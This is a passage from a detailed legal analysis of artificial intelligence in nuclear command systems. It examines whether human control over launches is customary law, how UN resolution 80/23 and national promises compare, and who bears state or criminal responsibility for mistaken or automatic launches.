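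It does not satisfy the other conditions, because they require judging events that have not yet happened when the system is switched on. No one can compare a response with a violation whose scale is unknown, or know that a future warning will fail. The mine comparison is weak for the same reason. IHL requires those who lay mines to take precautions about where the mines lie and whom they may hurt, and does not treat laying them as settling every later question. The same problem affects an automatic strike that a government defends under the ordinary targeting rules. Once no officers remain, no one can notice that a target is no longer military and cancel the attack.

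The reply is most persuasive in a narrower case. Suppose an enemy has destroyed one city and refused the government's formal demand to stop. The government then programs a single strike of similar size that will launch only if sensors confirm that another city has been hit and no surviving official cancels it within an hour. Apart from the Protocol's ban, this comes much closer to a lawful reprisal, because leaders have judged the first violation, given the warning and set a limit. The program still cannot take account of an enemy that fires once more and then offers to stop.

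## Whether human control has become a rule of customary law

Neither the NPT nor humanitarian law expressly requires a person to approve each nuclear launch, but most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of their weapons. Such promises can help create customary law only if governments act on them in the belief that the law requires it. A customary rule would bind all nine nuclear-armed states, whatever treaties they have joined. The promises differ in how much of the command chain they cover.

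### Three versions of the promise

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only that decision and does not mention the sensors that warn of an attack, the officers who assess the warning, or the systems that transmit the order.

Britain and France promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Their 2022 working paper with the United States used the same words and specified that the decisions were about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" extends the promise to warning and planning, and "executing" extends it to sending orders and launching. The word "critical" limits the promise, because nobody has settled which actions are critical. The Arms Control Association notes that states have no agreed definitions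 or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. "Involvement" alone is a weak requirement, since an officer who merely forwards a computer's report is involved, but the promise also requires control.

In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference kept the promise for both decisions but dropped the word "critical" from the 2022 wording, so on its face the newer version covers everything that informs the president's decision. The phrase "in the loop" remains vague.

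The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the broadest wording. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. This covers a router that carries messages in peacetime as well as the model that reports an attack. It is less clear what a person must do to control a system. An officer who can switch off a warning model has some control over it, but may be unable to tell that its latest report is wrong.

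In the false-warning case, the leader believes an AI system's mistaken report and orders a launch. The order satisfies the Chinese-American wording because a human made the decision and was free to refuse, and the wording does not require accurate information. A critic could object that a leader misled by a machine does not really control the decision, but by that standard neither does a leader misled by a human analyst.

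Whether the same launch is consistent with the British-French promise depends on what officers did with the report before it reached the leader. Merging the satellite and radar data is clearly critical to informing the decision. If officers compared the merged report with the direct sensor readings and could have rejected it, they had control and involvement, even though they reached the wrong answer. If they only passed it on, it is hard to say they controlled anything.

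The result under the Assembly's wording is doubtful for a similar reason. Officers may supervise a model without being able to judge its output in a few minutes. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon States to declare that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The warning model did not decide to launch, but the leader faced a decision only because of its report.

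| Test case | Control over the decision (China and the United States) | Control over critical actions (Britain and France) | Control over systems (General Assembly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | Satisfied | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Target options | Satisfied | Doubtful if nobody can check the casualty estimates | Doubtful if nobody can check the casualty estimates |
| Automatic retaliation | Disputed, because officers may say that switching the system on was the decision | Not satisfied, because no person takes part in executing the launch | Probably not satisfied, because the system starts the launch by itself |
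| Outside supplier | Satisfied | Doubtful if officers cannot inspect the model | Doubtful, because the people in control may be the supplier's |

All three versions require a human to be in control but do not specify whom that human must work for. An outside supplier's engineer who can alter a model from another country would therefore count as a human with control over it. The word "sovereign" suggests that Britain and France mean their own officials, but the Assembly's demand has no equivalent wording.

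### What the General Assembly adopted

Mexico began consultations on the resolution in July 2025. The UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the library record of the draft, lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors. Bolivia and Brazil were among those that joined later. Mexico introduced the draft in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, and stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' machine-generated record, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

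The Assembly acts through the resolution's four operative paragraphs. All the demands about human control apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", wording that avoids endorsing the weapons in the meantime.

1. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon States that have not done so to publish policies and doctrines that affirm human control and put it into practice. They should also inform "relevant forums" about these measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
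3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It places the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

"Demands" is a strong verb, but under the UN Charter the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters.

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes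 that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Six voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Russia called the initiative premature. Its delegate said that states had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be "speculative". He also wanted such discussions to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. His point about definitions has some merit, because the three versions of the promise differ so much. But a rule that a person must order each launch would not need a definition of AI, because it would apply equally to a modern model and to the simplest automatic switch.

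India said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could improve nuclear command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) also records doubts among the resolution's supporters. Switzerland voted in favour but said that the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon States had "still elected to turn their back".

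China and Pakistan did not mention the AI text when they explained other votes on 30 October. Israel and North Korea, which voted against it, did not mention it in their statements that day either.

It is unclear whether the Assembly adopted a successor resolution in its 2026 session. The First Committee was voting on nuclear texts in late October 2026, when it approved a Japanese resolution on abolition with 150 votes in favour, but Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) does not mention one on AI. A successor and the votes for it would matter because a series of resolutions is stronger evidence of customary law than a single one.

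### Why Britain and France opposed a text that cites their policy

In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly takes note of the British-French promise and quotes it, but both governments voted against the resolution. The *Explanation of vote* (2025) by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the French delegate delivered on 31 October, gives only one reason, that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The three governments then repeated their own promise almost word for word.

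The complaint about balance is accurate, because the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and not for warning or network defence. But India and Japan, which had the same complaint, abstained, and Australia, which also wanted more about the opportunities, voted in favour. A lack of balance therefore does not fully explain a vote against.

The operative paragraphs suggest a better explanation, though neither government has confirmed it. The Assembly quoted the promise in the preamble but demanded human control over whole systems. A government that kept humans in charge of every critical action but let software route its messages unsupervised could keep the promise without meeting that demand. The resolution also asks governments to publish how they put human control into practice. Britain and France would then have to explain which actions they consider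 critical, and other states could hold them to that explanation.

Britain and France seem to object to the nuclear text rather than to UN resolutions on military AI in general. In the same session, the General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia opposed it, but Britain and France neither voted against it nor abstained.

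The three governments may also have voted against the AI resolution out of concern about legal consequences. In the same statement, they rejected any argument that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021 and bans nuclear weapons for its parties, contributes to customary law. They made no such point about the AI resolution, so it would be a guess to say that they were trying to stop a customary rule from forming.

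### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

The table sets each nuclear-armed state's vote beside its own public position, mostly as the Arms Control Association records it.

| State | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Public position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Russia | Against | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" |
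| United Kingdom | Against | Control and involvement for critical actions; "human political control" of its weapons at all times |
| France | Against | Control and involvement for critical actions |
| China | Abstained | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Abstained | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use the weapons |
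| Israel | Against | No known promise |
| North Korea | Against | No known promise |

In the United States, section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 gives the principle of positive human action a basis in statute. Legislation counts as state practice in customary law, so the section is good evidence of American practice. But it states only a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle, and Congress can repeal it. The principle also covers only the execution of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who acted on a false warning would not violate it.

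In December 2024 Russia told the UN that human control was "an important constraint" on weapons with AI and that the person who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. In the same comment it opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because it has no clear definition in international law. Pakistan used that term when it urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle.

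China's arms control white paper of November 2025 called it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". This wording is broader than what Xi affirmed with Biden and closer to what the Assembly demanded days later, but it does not mention nuclear weapons, and China still abstained in the Assembly's vote. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, made his country's promise to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026.

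North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces comes closest to an official claim against requiring human control. If an attack endangers the country's command system, the law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. It also gives the country's leader all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. "Automatically" might mean that officers would follow standing orders, so the law does not show that a machine would launch the weapons.

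States without nuclear weapons have also taken positions. At a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, 60 of the roughly 100 countries attending adopted a non-binding "blueprint", according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The blueprint repeats the British-French wording almost exactly. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower wording with Biden.

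The parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made the latest statement on human control at their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. They warned that AI in command and "early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, as The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports. The treaty has 75 parties, and another 46 countries attended as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The declaration shows that many governments want human control to cover early warning too, but their call for other states to act is weak evidence that those states already have a legal duty to do so.

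### The test for custom

The International Court of Justice set out the usual test for a customary rule in the North Sea continental shelf case of 1969. State practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform", including among states whose interests the rule specially affects. States must also believe that the law requires the practice, a belief known as *opinio juris*. Governments observe diplomatic ceremony almost without exception, for example, but the Court said they do so only out of courtesy, convenience or tradition, not legal duty.

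States seem fairly uniform in leaving the launch decision to people. Lin knew of no arrangement in which anyone other than national leaders decides on nuclear use. Even Perimeter, as its former insiders describe it, left the final decision to officers in a bunker. But outsiders know little about most command systems, and the UN's International Law Commission has observed that it is difficult to see how confidential conduct could contribute to custom before a state reveals it. A secret rule that two officers must check every AI warning would make a country safer but would not help establish a legal duty.

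The motives behind the visible practice are also uncertain. Leaders who refuse to let a machine launch nuclear weapons may believe that the law forbids it, but they may equally distrust the software or want to keep the decision for themselves. In 1996 the International Court of Justice faced the same difficulty with the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, and declined to infer a legal ban from it.

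The weight that nuclear-armed states should have is disputed. They are the only states that can obey or break a rule on nuclear command, which is a strong reason to count them as specially affected. Others can reply that a mistaken launch would kill people in countries without nuclear weapons. Judge Shi Jiuyong of China made a related objection in a declaration attached to the 1996 opinion, arguing that giving special weight to the states that rely on nuclear deterrence would violate the equality of states.

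The reply is a good reason to take the views of non-nuclear states seriously when assessing *opinio juris*. It does not supply the missing state practice, because these states do not operate nuclear command systems, even if a hundred of them believe that such systems must stay under human control.

The Court's 1996 opinion also states that General Assembly resolutions can provide evidence of a customary rule or an emerging *opinio juris*, even though they do not bind states. Whether a resolution provides such evidence depends on its content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it, and whether states regard it as expressing law. A series of resolutions may show *opinio juris* developing over time.

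Resolution 80/23 is mostly political in content. Apart from the verb "demands", nothing in it suggests an existing legal duty. It cites neither humanitarian law nor any other rule that would require human control. It urges governments to adopt policies and treats common understandings of human control as still to be developed. Australia, which voted for it, described it as a "demand signal" about human control, a term governments do not usually use for a rule they think already exists.

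A 1961 resolution used much stronger legal language but still did not establish a customary rule. In it, the Assembly declared that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter and be contrary to international law. It passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and one nuclear power, the Soviet Union, voted in favour. In 1996 the Court found that this resolution and later ones like it showed deep concern but did not establish *opinio juris*, because so many states had opposed them or abstained.

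By the Court's method, resolution 80/23 cannot establish a customary rule. The 1961 resolution and its later companion resolutions were not enough to establish one, and resolution 80/23 has weaker legal language than the 1961 text. No nuclear-armed state supported it, although a smaller share of the states voting opposed it or abstained, about 31 per cent compared with 46 per cent in 1961.

### An emerging rule or a shared policy

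No state openly claims a right to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, though North Korea's ambiguous law comes closest. This gives supporters of an emerging rule an argument that opponents of nuclear weapons lacked in 1996. A customary ban on nuclear use conflicted with the practice of deterrence, since several powerful states openly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed some kind of human control. Four of these seven voted against resolution 80/23, but in their explanations they objected to the text without rejecting the principle that humans should decide.

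Some governments also treat human control as a legal requirement. Costa Rica told the 2026 NPT review conference that it is an obligation derived from humanitarian law. If so, no new customary rule is needed, because the duty follows from rules that already bind every state. But lawyers disagree about whether the targeting rules require a person to make the judgement or only require a lawful result, and one delegation's statement does not settle the question. The conference dropped the human-control wording from its later drafts.

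One reason to call these promises policies is the language the nuclear-armed states use. Congress used the word "policy". In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly described the British-French promise as a "long-standing policy", though the two governments prefer "commitment". The 2026 American report describes what the United States will do rather than what the law requires of it. Pakistan supports a principle that it wants others to endorse.

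Calling a commitment a policy does not settle whether the law also requires it, because governments often adopt policies of obeying the law. American policy, for example, requires nuclear plans to comply with the law of armed conflict, and the United States has separately said that the law of war governs nuclear weapons. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has clearly said that international law requires a human to decide on nuclear use. Without such statements, promises of human control are better evidence of a shared policy than of customary law.

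A narrow rule could still develop from the seven states' positions, which overlap only in requiring that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The countries that endorsed the Seoul blueprint support the British-French wording, but China, India and Russia have not adopted it. The Assembly's wording received 118 votes, none from a nuclear-armed state. Any customary rule that forms in the near future is therefore likely to cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

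A customary rule requiring human control would do little to limit the use of AI in warning or planning. A leader who launches on a false warning from an AI system would comply with the rule, as would one who chooses a strike from a faulty AI-generated list. The rule would matter most for automatic retaliation, although its application there would also be disputed.

If a state announced that its computers could launch nuclear weapons without further orders, other governments' reactions would be a good test of whether the rule exists. Protests from its rivals that the system was illegal would be strong evidence of *opinio juris*. If they instead called it reckless and built something similar, the principle would turn out to have been a policy rather than a legal rule. Russia, Britain, France and the United States voted against resolution 80/23, but they could hardly claim the exception for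 persistent objectors, because all four have endorsed the principle on which a narrow rule would rest.

### Whether a promise can bind the state that made it

A government can also bind itself without any customary rule. In 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued France over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The promise was binding because France had made it publicly and intended to be bound, and no other state had to accept it. The Court added that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted narrowly.

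Britain, France and the United States have made their promise publicly and repeated it several times, but it is vague. France's statements of 1974 concerned an act that anyone could identify, whereas a court applying the three governments' promise would first have to decide which actions are "critical" to a nuclear decision. Biden and Xi were clearer about what humans should control, but they affirmed a "need" for human control and did not undertake to maintain it.

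India's statement of February 2026 is closer in form to the French ones, because the foreign secretary, a senior official, told an international body plainly what India would do in future. But nothing in his wording shows that India intended a legal obligation, and three months earlier its delegate had said that the subject needed more deliberation because states did not agree on the basic concepts. A court applying the restrictive interpretation of 1974 would probably not find India bound. If it did, the obligation would cover only India's decisions about its own weapons and would not bind the other eight nuclear-armed states.

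## Who answers for an unlawful or accidental launch, and before whom

Under international law, an unlawful launch can make the state responsible, make the people who planned or ordered it guilty of a crime, or both. A state can owe reparation for a disaster that none of its officials intended, but an international court can usually convict people only for what they meant or knew. A faulty AI system therefore complicates the law on individual responsibility more than the law on state responsibility.

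### When a launch is the state's act

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state cannot defend itself by showing that it followed its own constitution.

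Attribution is simple when a person gives the order. The conduct of any state organ, whether a president or a duty officer, is an act of the state. The state also answers for officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, including a rogue launch crew. In the false-warning and target-options cases, the launch is the state's act whether the leader or the staff made the mistake.

Automatic retaliation is a harder case because, according to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state can act only through people, so some person or group must have acted or failed to act. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that if operators have no real influence over what a system does, there may be no conduct of theirs to attribute, but that wrongful conduct involving AI can always be traced to human choices.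 Here, leaders commissioned the system, engineers set the conditions for a launch, and officers switched it on. The Commission asks whether an event is "sufficiently connected" to such conduct, and a launch that follows automatically from switching the system on clearly is. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) similarly argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility.

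The answer is the same if the system malfunctions and fires although no nuclear weapon has gone off. A state can be responsible for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. Nobody in Albania acted when the mines exploded, but the government knew, or must have known, that they were there and gave no warning. By the same reasoning, a ministry that connects a poorly tested program to its missiles is responsible for what the program does.

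An accidental launch by a state's armed forces is that state's act whether a fault in the machine or human error caused it, though governments may be tempted to blame the machine. This applied to India in March 2022, when one of its cruise missiles, without a warhead, landed in Pakistan. India at first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Its air force later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and it dismissed three of them.

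### Whether a software fault excuses the state

For a state to be responsible, the launch must also breach an obligation. International law has no general requirement that the state intended harm or caused damage, but particular rules may require either. The duty to take feasible precautions is a duty of care, so a state that had thoroughly tested its warning model and checked the other sensors might not have breached it. The ban on using force may be stricter, though states have never settled whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a launch.

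A state in breach could plead force majeure under Article 23. It would have to show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to comply. The plea covers only involuntary conduct, so it fails in the false-warning case, where the AI system misled the leader but the leader still chose to launch and could have waited.

The plea is more plausible when an automatic system fires because of a fault, since nobody chose to launch. But it is unavailable if the event was of an easily foreseeable kind, and after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 it is hard to call a computer fault in nuclear command unforeseeable. A state also cannot rely on the plea if it brought about the situation by neglect, "even if the resulting injury itself was accidental and unintended".

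The Commission's examples are much smaller accidents. In 1906 a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship mortally wounded an American officer as his ship entered the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States accepted that it was an accident but still obtained reparation, arguing that the French officers in charge had not taken proper precautions. In 1915 German airmen negligently bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds, in neutral Switzerland. Germany promised to punish the airmen and pay for the damage.

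A state that contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith may still rely on force majeure, provided its conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen. The defence would be strongest if foreign hackers caused the launch by a method that no competent engineer had anticipated, in a system that the state had carefully isolated and tested. Critics could answer that the state's decision to let a machine launch weapons without a person was itself a substantial cause. That answer is persuasive, because a crew that had to turn keys could have stopped the launch.

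The related excuses of distress and necessity fit even worse. A state cannot plead distress, which covers officials trying to save lives in their care, if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril. It cannot plead necessity if the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation, as a nuclear strike almost certainly would.

### The supplier and its government

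A state that uses an outside supplier's model answers for its own officers' decision to rely on it. It answers for the supplier's engineers only if they exercise governmental authority on its behalf, or act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The same test determines whether the supplier's home state answers for them. If an allied government built the model itself, that government answers for its engineers' conduct, and both states may be responsible for the same launch.

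International courts have disagreed about how much control makes a state responsible for an armed group's violations. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had effective control of the operations in which rebels committed violations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted overall control of the group as enough. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian action, favours the tribunal's test for military AI, because opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation.

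This overstates the problem for nuclear command. Both tests concern people outside the state's own organs, so if a ministry's officers used the software, nobody has to prove that the ministry "directed" it. The choice of test matters mainly when a private vendor's engineers cause a launch by changing the model. The International Court of Justice rejected the looser test for state responsibility in 2007, so victims would probably have to show that the state controlled the engineers' work on that change.

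Besides paying compensation, a state responsible for wrongful conduct must stop it and offer appropriate guarantees that it will not recur, as Boutin notes. After an accidental launch, that could mean disconnecting the system that caused it.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Many discussions of military AI warn of a "responsibility gap". Applied to a nuclear launch, the argument is:

1. No human intended the unlawful result.
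2. A court cannot try a machine.
3. Therefore, nobody answers for the result.

Chang (2025) similarly warns in *Taming the Terminator* that AI weapons operating beyond meaningful human control would challenge both command responsibility and individual guilt for war crimes.

The conclusion is too broad, because the state answers even if no individual does. The argument is stronger if limited to criminal guilt. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the court jurisdiction only over "natural persons", so the court cannot try a machine. But the argument holds only if no human had the necessary intent, which is not always true.

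Article 30 of the Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so neither recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) nor carelessness is enough. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it negates the mental element of the crime.

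The two most relevant war crimes are intentionally directing an attack at civilians and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. The Protocol's proportionality rule does not include the words "clearly" and "overall", so a strike can break that rule without being a crime under the Statute.

### The leader, the planners and the developers

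In the false-warning case, the leader wrongly believes the enemy has attacked but may know who will die. A leader who retaliates by aiming at a city's inhabitants still intends to attack civilians. The mistake matters more if the leader aims at missile bases, because a leader who expects a large military advantage may not know that the civilian harm is clearly excessive.

In the target-options case, the tool estimated that the ground burst would kill 4,000 people, when the correct figure was 13,000. Suppose that 13,000 deaths would be clearly excessive. A leader who relied on the lower figure did not know the strike would be excessive and is not guilty. Planners who forgot about fallout were careless, but carelessness of this kind is not a crime under the Statute. A planner who knew the estimate was too low and hid this to get the strike approved could be guilty under Article 25 of committing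 the crime through the leader, even though the leader is innocent.

Automatic retaliation is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because leaders who point the system at cities mean it to kill civilians whenever it fires. A person who sets a deadly trap usually intends what happens when someone springs it, even while hoping that nobody comes. Defence lawyers could still argue that the leaders hoped to deter an attack and were never aware that a launch "will occur". No international court has decided this for a nuclear system. The argument for a gap is stronger if the system fires because of a fault, since the leaders meant it to fire only after an attack.

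Under Article 25, an engineer who provides the means for a crime is guilty of assisting it only if they meant to make the crime easier to commit, and an ordinary developer of warning software does not. The article also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it. An engineer who adjusted a targeting model for strikes on civilians, knowing that the planners intended such strikes, could be guilty under this second rule.

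Command responsibility appears to avoid the problem of intent. Under Article 28, a military commander is guilty if he "should have known" that his forces were committing or about to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This standard is close to negligence. A prosecutor might want to treat the AI model as the subordinate of a negligent commander.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute does not allow an AI system to be treated as a commander's subordinate. It requires subordinates who commit crimes, and only natural persons can do that under the Statute. Article 22 also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Article 28 could still apply to a general who should have known that a planner was hiding fallout deaths. It would not apply if the planner had merely been careless,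 because the general's guilt depends on a subordinate's crime and carelessness alone would not make the planner guilty of one.

A civilian leader is harder to convict than a military commander, because the prosecutor must show that the leader knew of subordinates' crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Some heads of government might count as military commanders because they order the launch themselves, but neither test makes them guilty of a machine's error.

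The Geneva Conventions list serious crimes, known as grave breaches, which include wilful killing. The victims must be people the Conventions protect, so most inhabitants of an enemy city do not qualify. Additional Protocol I added wilful attacks on civilians to the list. The Yugoslav tribunal interpreted "wilfully" as including recklessness when it convicted Galić. A leader who suspected that a supposed missile base was really a town, and ordered a strike without checking, might therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. Britain and France could reply that their nuclear declarations exclude the breaches the Protocol added.

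A gap in accountability remains for people who carelessly cause an unlawful launch, but national law can hold some of them responsible. Military codes commonly punish neglect of duty, and India did not need to prove a war crime to dismiss the three officers.

### Nuclear weapons in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute prohibits several weapons by name, including poison, gas, expanding bullets and blinding lasers, but not nuclear weapons. It also has a general clause, Article 8(2)(b)(xx), on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. It applies only to weapons that are subject to a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex to the Statute. States have never adopted an annex, so the clause does not currently apply to any weapon.

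Using a nuclear weapon is therefore not in itself a crime under the Statute. A prosecutor would have to rely on the rules against attacking civilians and causing excessive harm, which apply to any weapon. The prosecutor could also charge crimes against humanity if the launch was part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and followed a state policy. That charge would fit a deliberate campaign against cities better than a single mistaken launch.

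### Which bodies have authority over which states

The table shows which nuclear-armed states the main international bodies have jurisdiction over. "General acceptance" means that a state has agreed in advance that other states can sue it at the International Court of Justice if they have made the same commitment.

| State | Party to the Rome Statute | General acceptance of the International Court of Justice | Security Council veto | Acceptance of the Protocol's fact-finding commission |
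|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No, ended in 1986 | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | Yes | No, withdrawn in 2019 |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, but with a nuclear exclusion | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No, ended in 1974 | Yes | No |
| China | No | No | Yes | No |
| India | No | Yes, but not for armed conflict | No | No |
| Pakistan | No | Yes, but not for armed conflict or national security | No | No |
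| Israel | No | No, ended in 1985 | No | No |
| North Korea | No | No | No | No |

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can act if the accused is a national of a state party or the crime took place on a party's territory. An American or Russian leader could therefore face charges over a strike on Germany or Japan. If India attacked Pakistan, or the United States attacked Russia, the court would have no jurisdiction unless the attacked state accepted its jurisdiction over that crime or the Security Council referred the matter. For the crime of aggression, the court cannot try nationals of non-parties without a Security Council referral.

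Heads of state have no immunity before the International Criminal Court, but the court relies on states to arrest suspects. In 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, and Russia has not handed him over.

France joined the Rome Statute with a declaration that Article 8, on war crimes, relates solely to conventional weapons and cannot regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. The Statute forbids reservations, so the declaration can only be an interpretation, which would not bind the judges. The interpretation is weak because the rule against clearly excessive harm has no exception for any weapon. France has a better argument about the clause on prohibited weapons, which would cover nuclear weapons only if states added them by amendment. The declaration does not mention genocide or crimes against humanity, which are in other articles.

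### The Marshall Islands cases

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the claims against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) records the Marshall Islands' allegation that Britain had breached Article VI of the NPT by acting to "qualitatively improve" its nuclear weapons system while failing to pursue negotiations. A ruling on that claim would have tested part of the argument about AI and arms racing, because it could have shown whether such modernisation, perhaps including new command software, counts against a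 state.

Britain replied that the two countries had no dispute when the case began. The judges agreed, applying a demanding test under which the evidence had to show that Britain was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied on its statements at a UN meeting in September 2013 and at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, and on the two countries' votes on UN disarmament resolutions. The judges found the statements insufficient because they gave no details of British conduct. They also warned against inferring a dispute from votes on resolutions that contain many different proposals, and held that filing the case could not itself create the dispute.

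The judges split eight to eight in the case against Britain, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote decided it in Britain's favour, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016). Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a law firm's summary, reports votes of nine to seven in favour of India and Pakistan. The court never considered whether any of the three states had breached its duties.

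A future claimant could avoid this problem by first sending a detailed complaint and waiting for a reply. That would be difficult for AI in NC3, because another government is unlikely to know enough about secret software to write one. Britain also made a repeat of the case much harder in 2017, when it excluded claims about nuclear weapons and disarmament from its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, unless the other four nuclear-weapon States under the NPT also consent to that jurisdiction.

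### Why no NPT body judges Article VI

The NPT has no clause sending disputes to a court and no committee that can find a party in breach of Article VI. This follows partly from the treaty's design. The two superpowers that wrote most of it put the duty to accept inspections on non-nuclear-weapon States. Disarmament was to come through later agreements "under strict and effective international control", which would have their own inspectors. The parties have never concluded the disarmament treaty that Article VI envisages, so no inspectors have been appointed under it.

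Review conferences discuss compliance, but they work by consensus, so a government accused of a breach can block a finding against itself. Changing this would require an amendment supported by all five nuclear-weapon States.

### The Security Council, the IAEA and the fact-finding commission

The Security Council can order states to stop using force and can impose sanctions. But its five permanent members are the NPT's five nuclear-weapon States, and each can veto any such decision, including one about its own launch. A permanent member can also veto a resolution calling on it to comply with a court judgment, as the United States did in 1986 after the International Court of Justice ruled in favour of Nicaragua.

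A permanent member of the UN Security Council cannot use its veto to stop an ICC investigation that is already within the court's jurisdiction. The Council can suspend an investigation for 12 months at a time, but only by adopting a resolution, which another permanent member could veto. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no veto, so they are more exposed to Council action unless a permanent member shields them.

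The International Atomic Energy Agency can report breaches of safeguards to the UN Security Council. Its inspectors check nuclear material, not command software, so they would have no basis for reporting a faulty warning model. A 1986 convention requires governments to notify other states or the agency of certain nuclear accidents, but lets them choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

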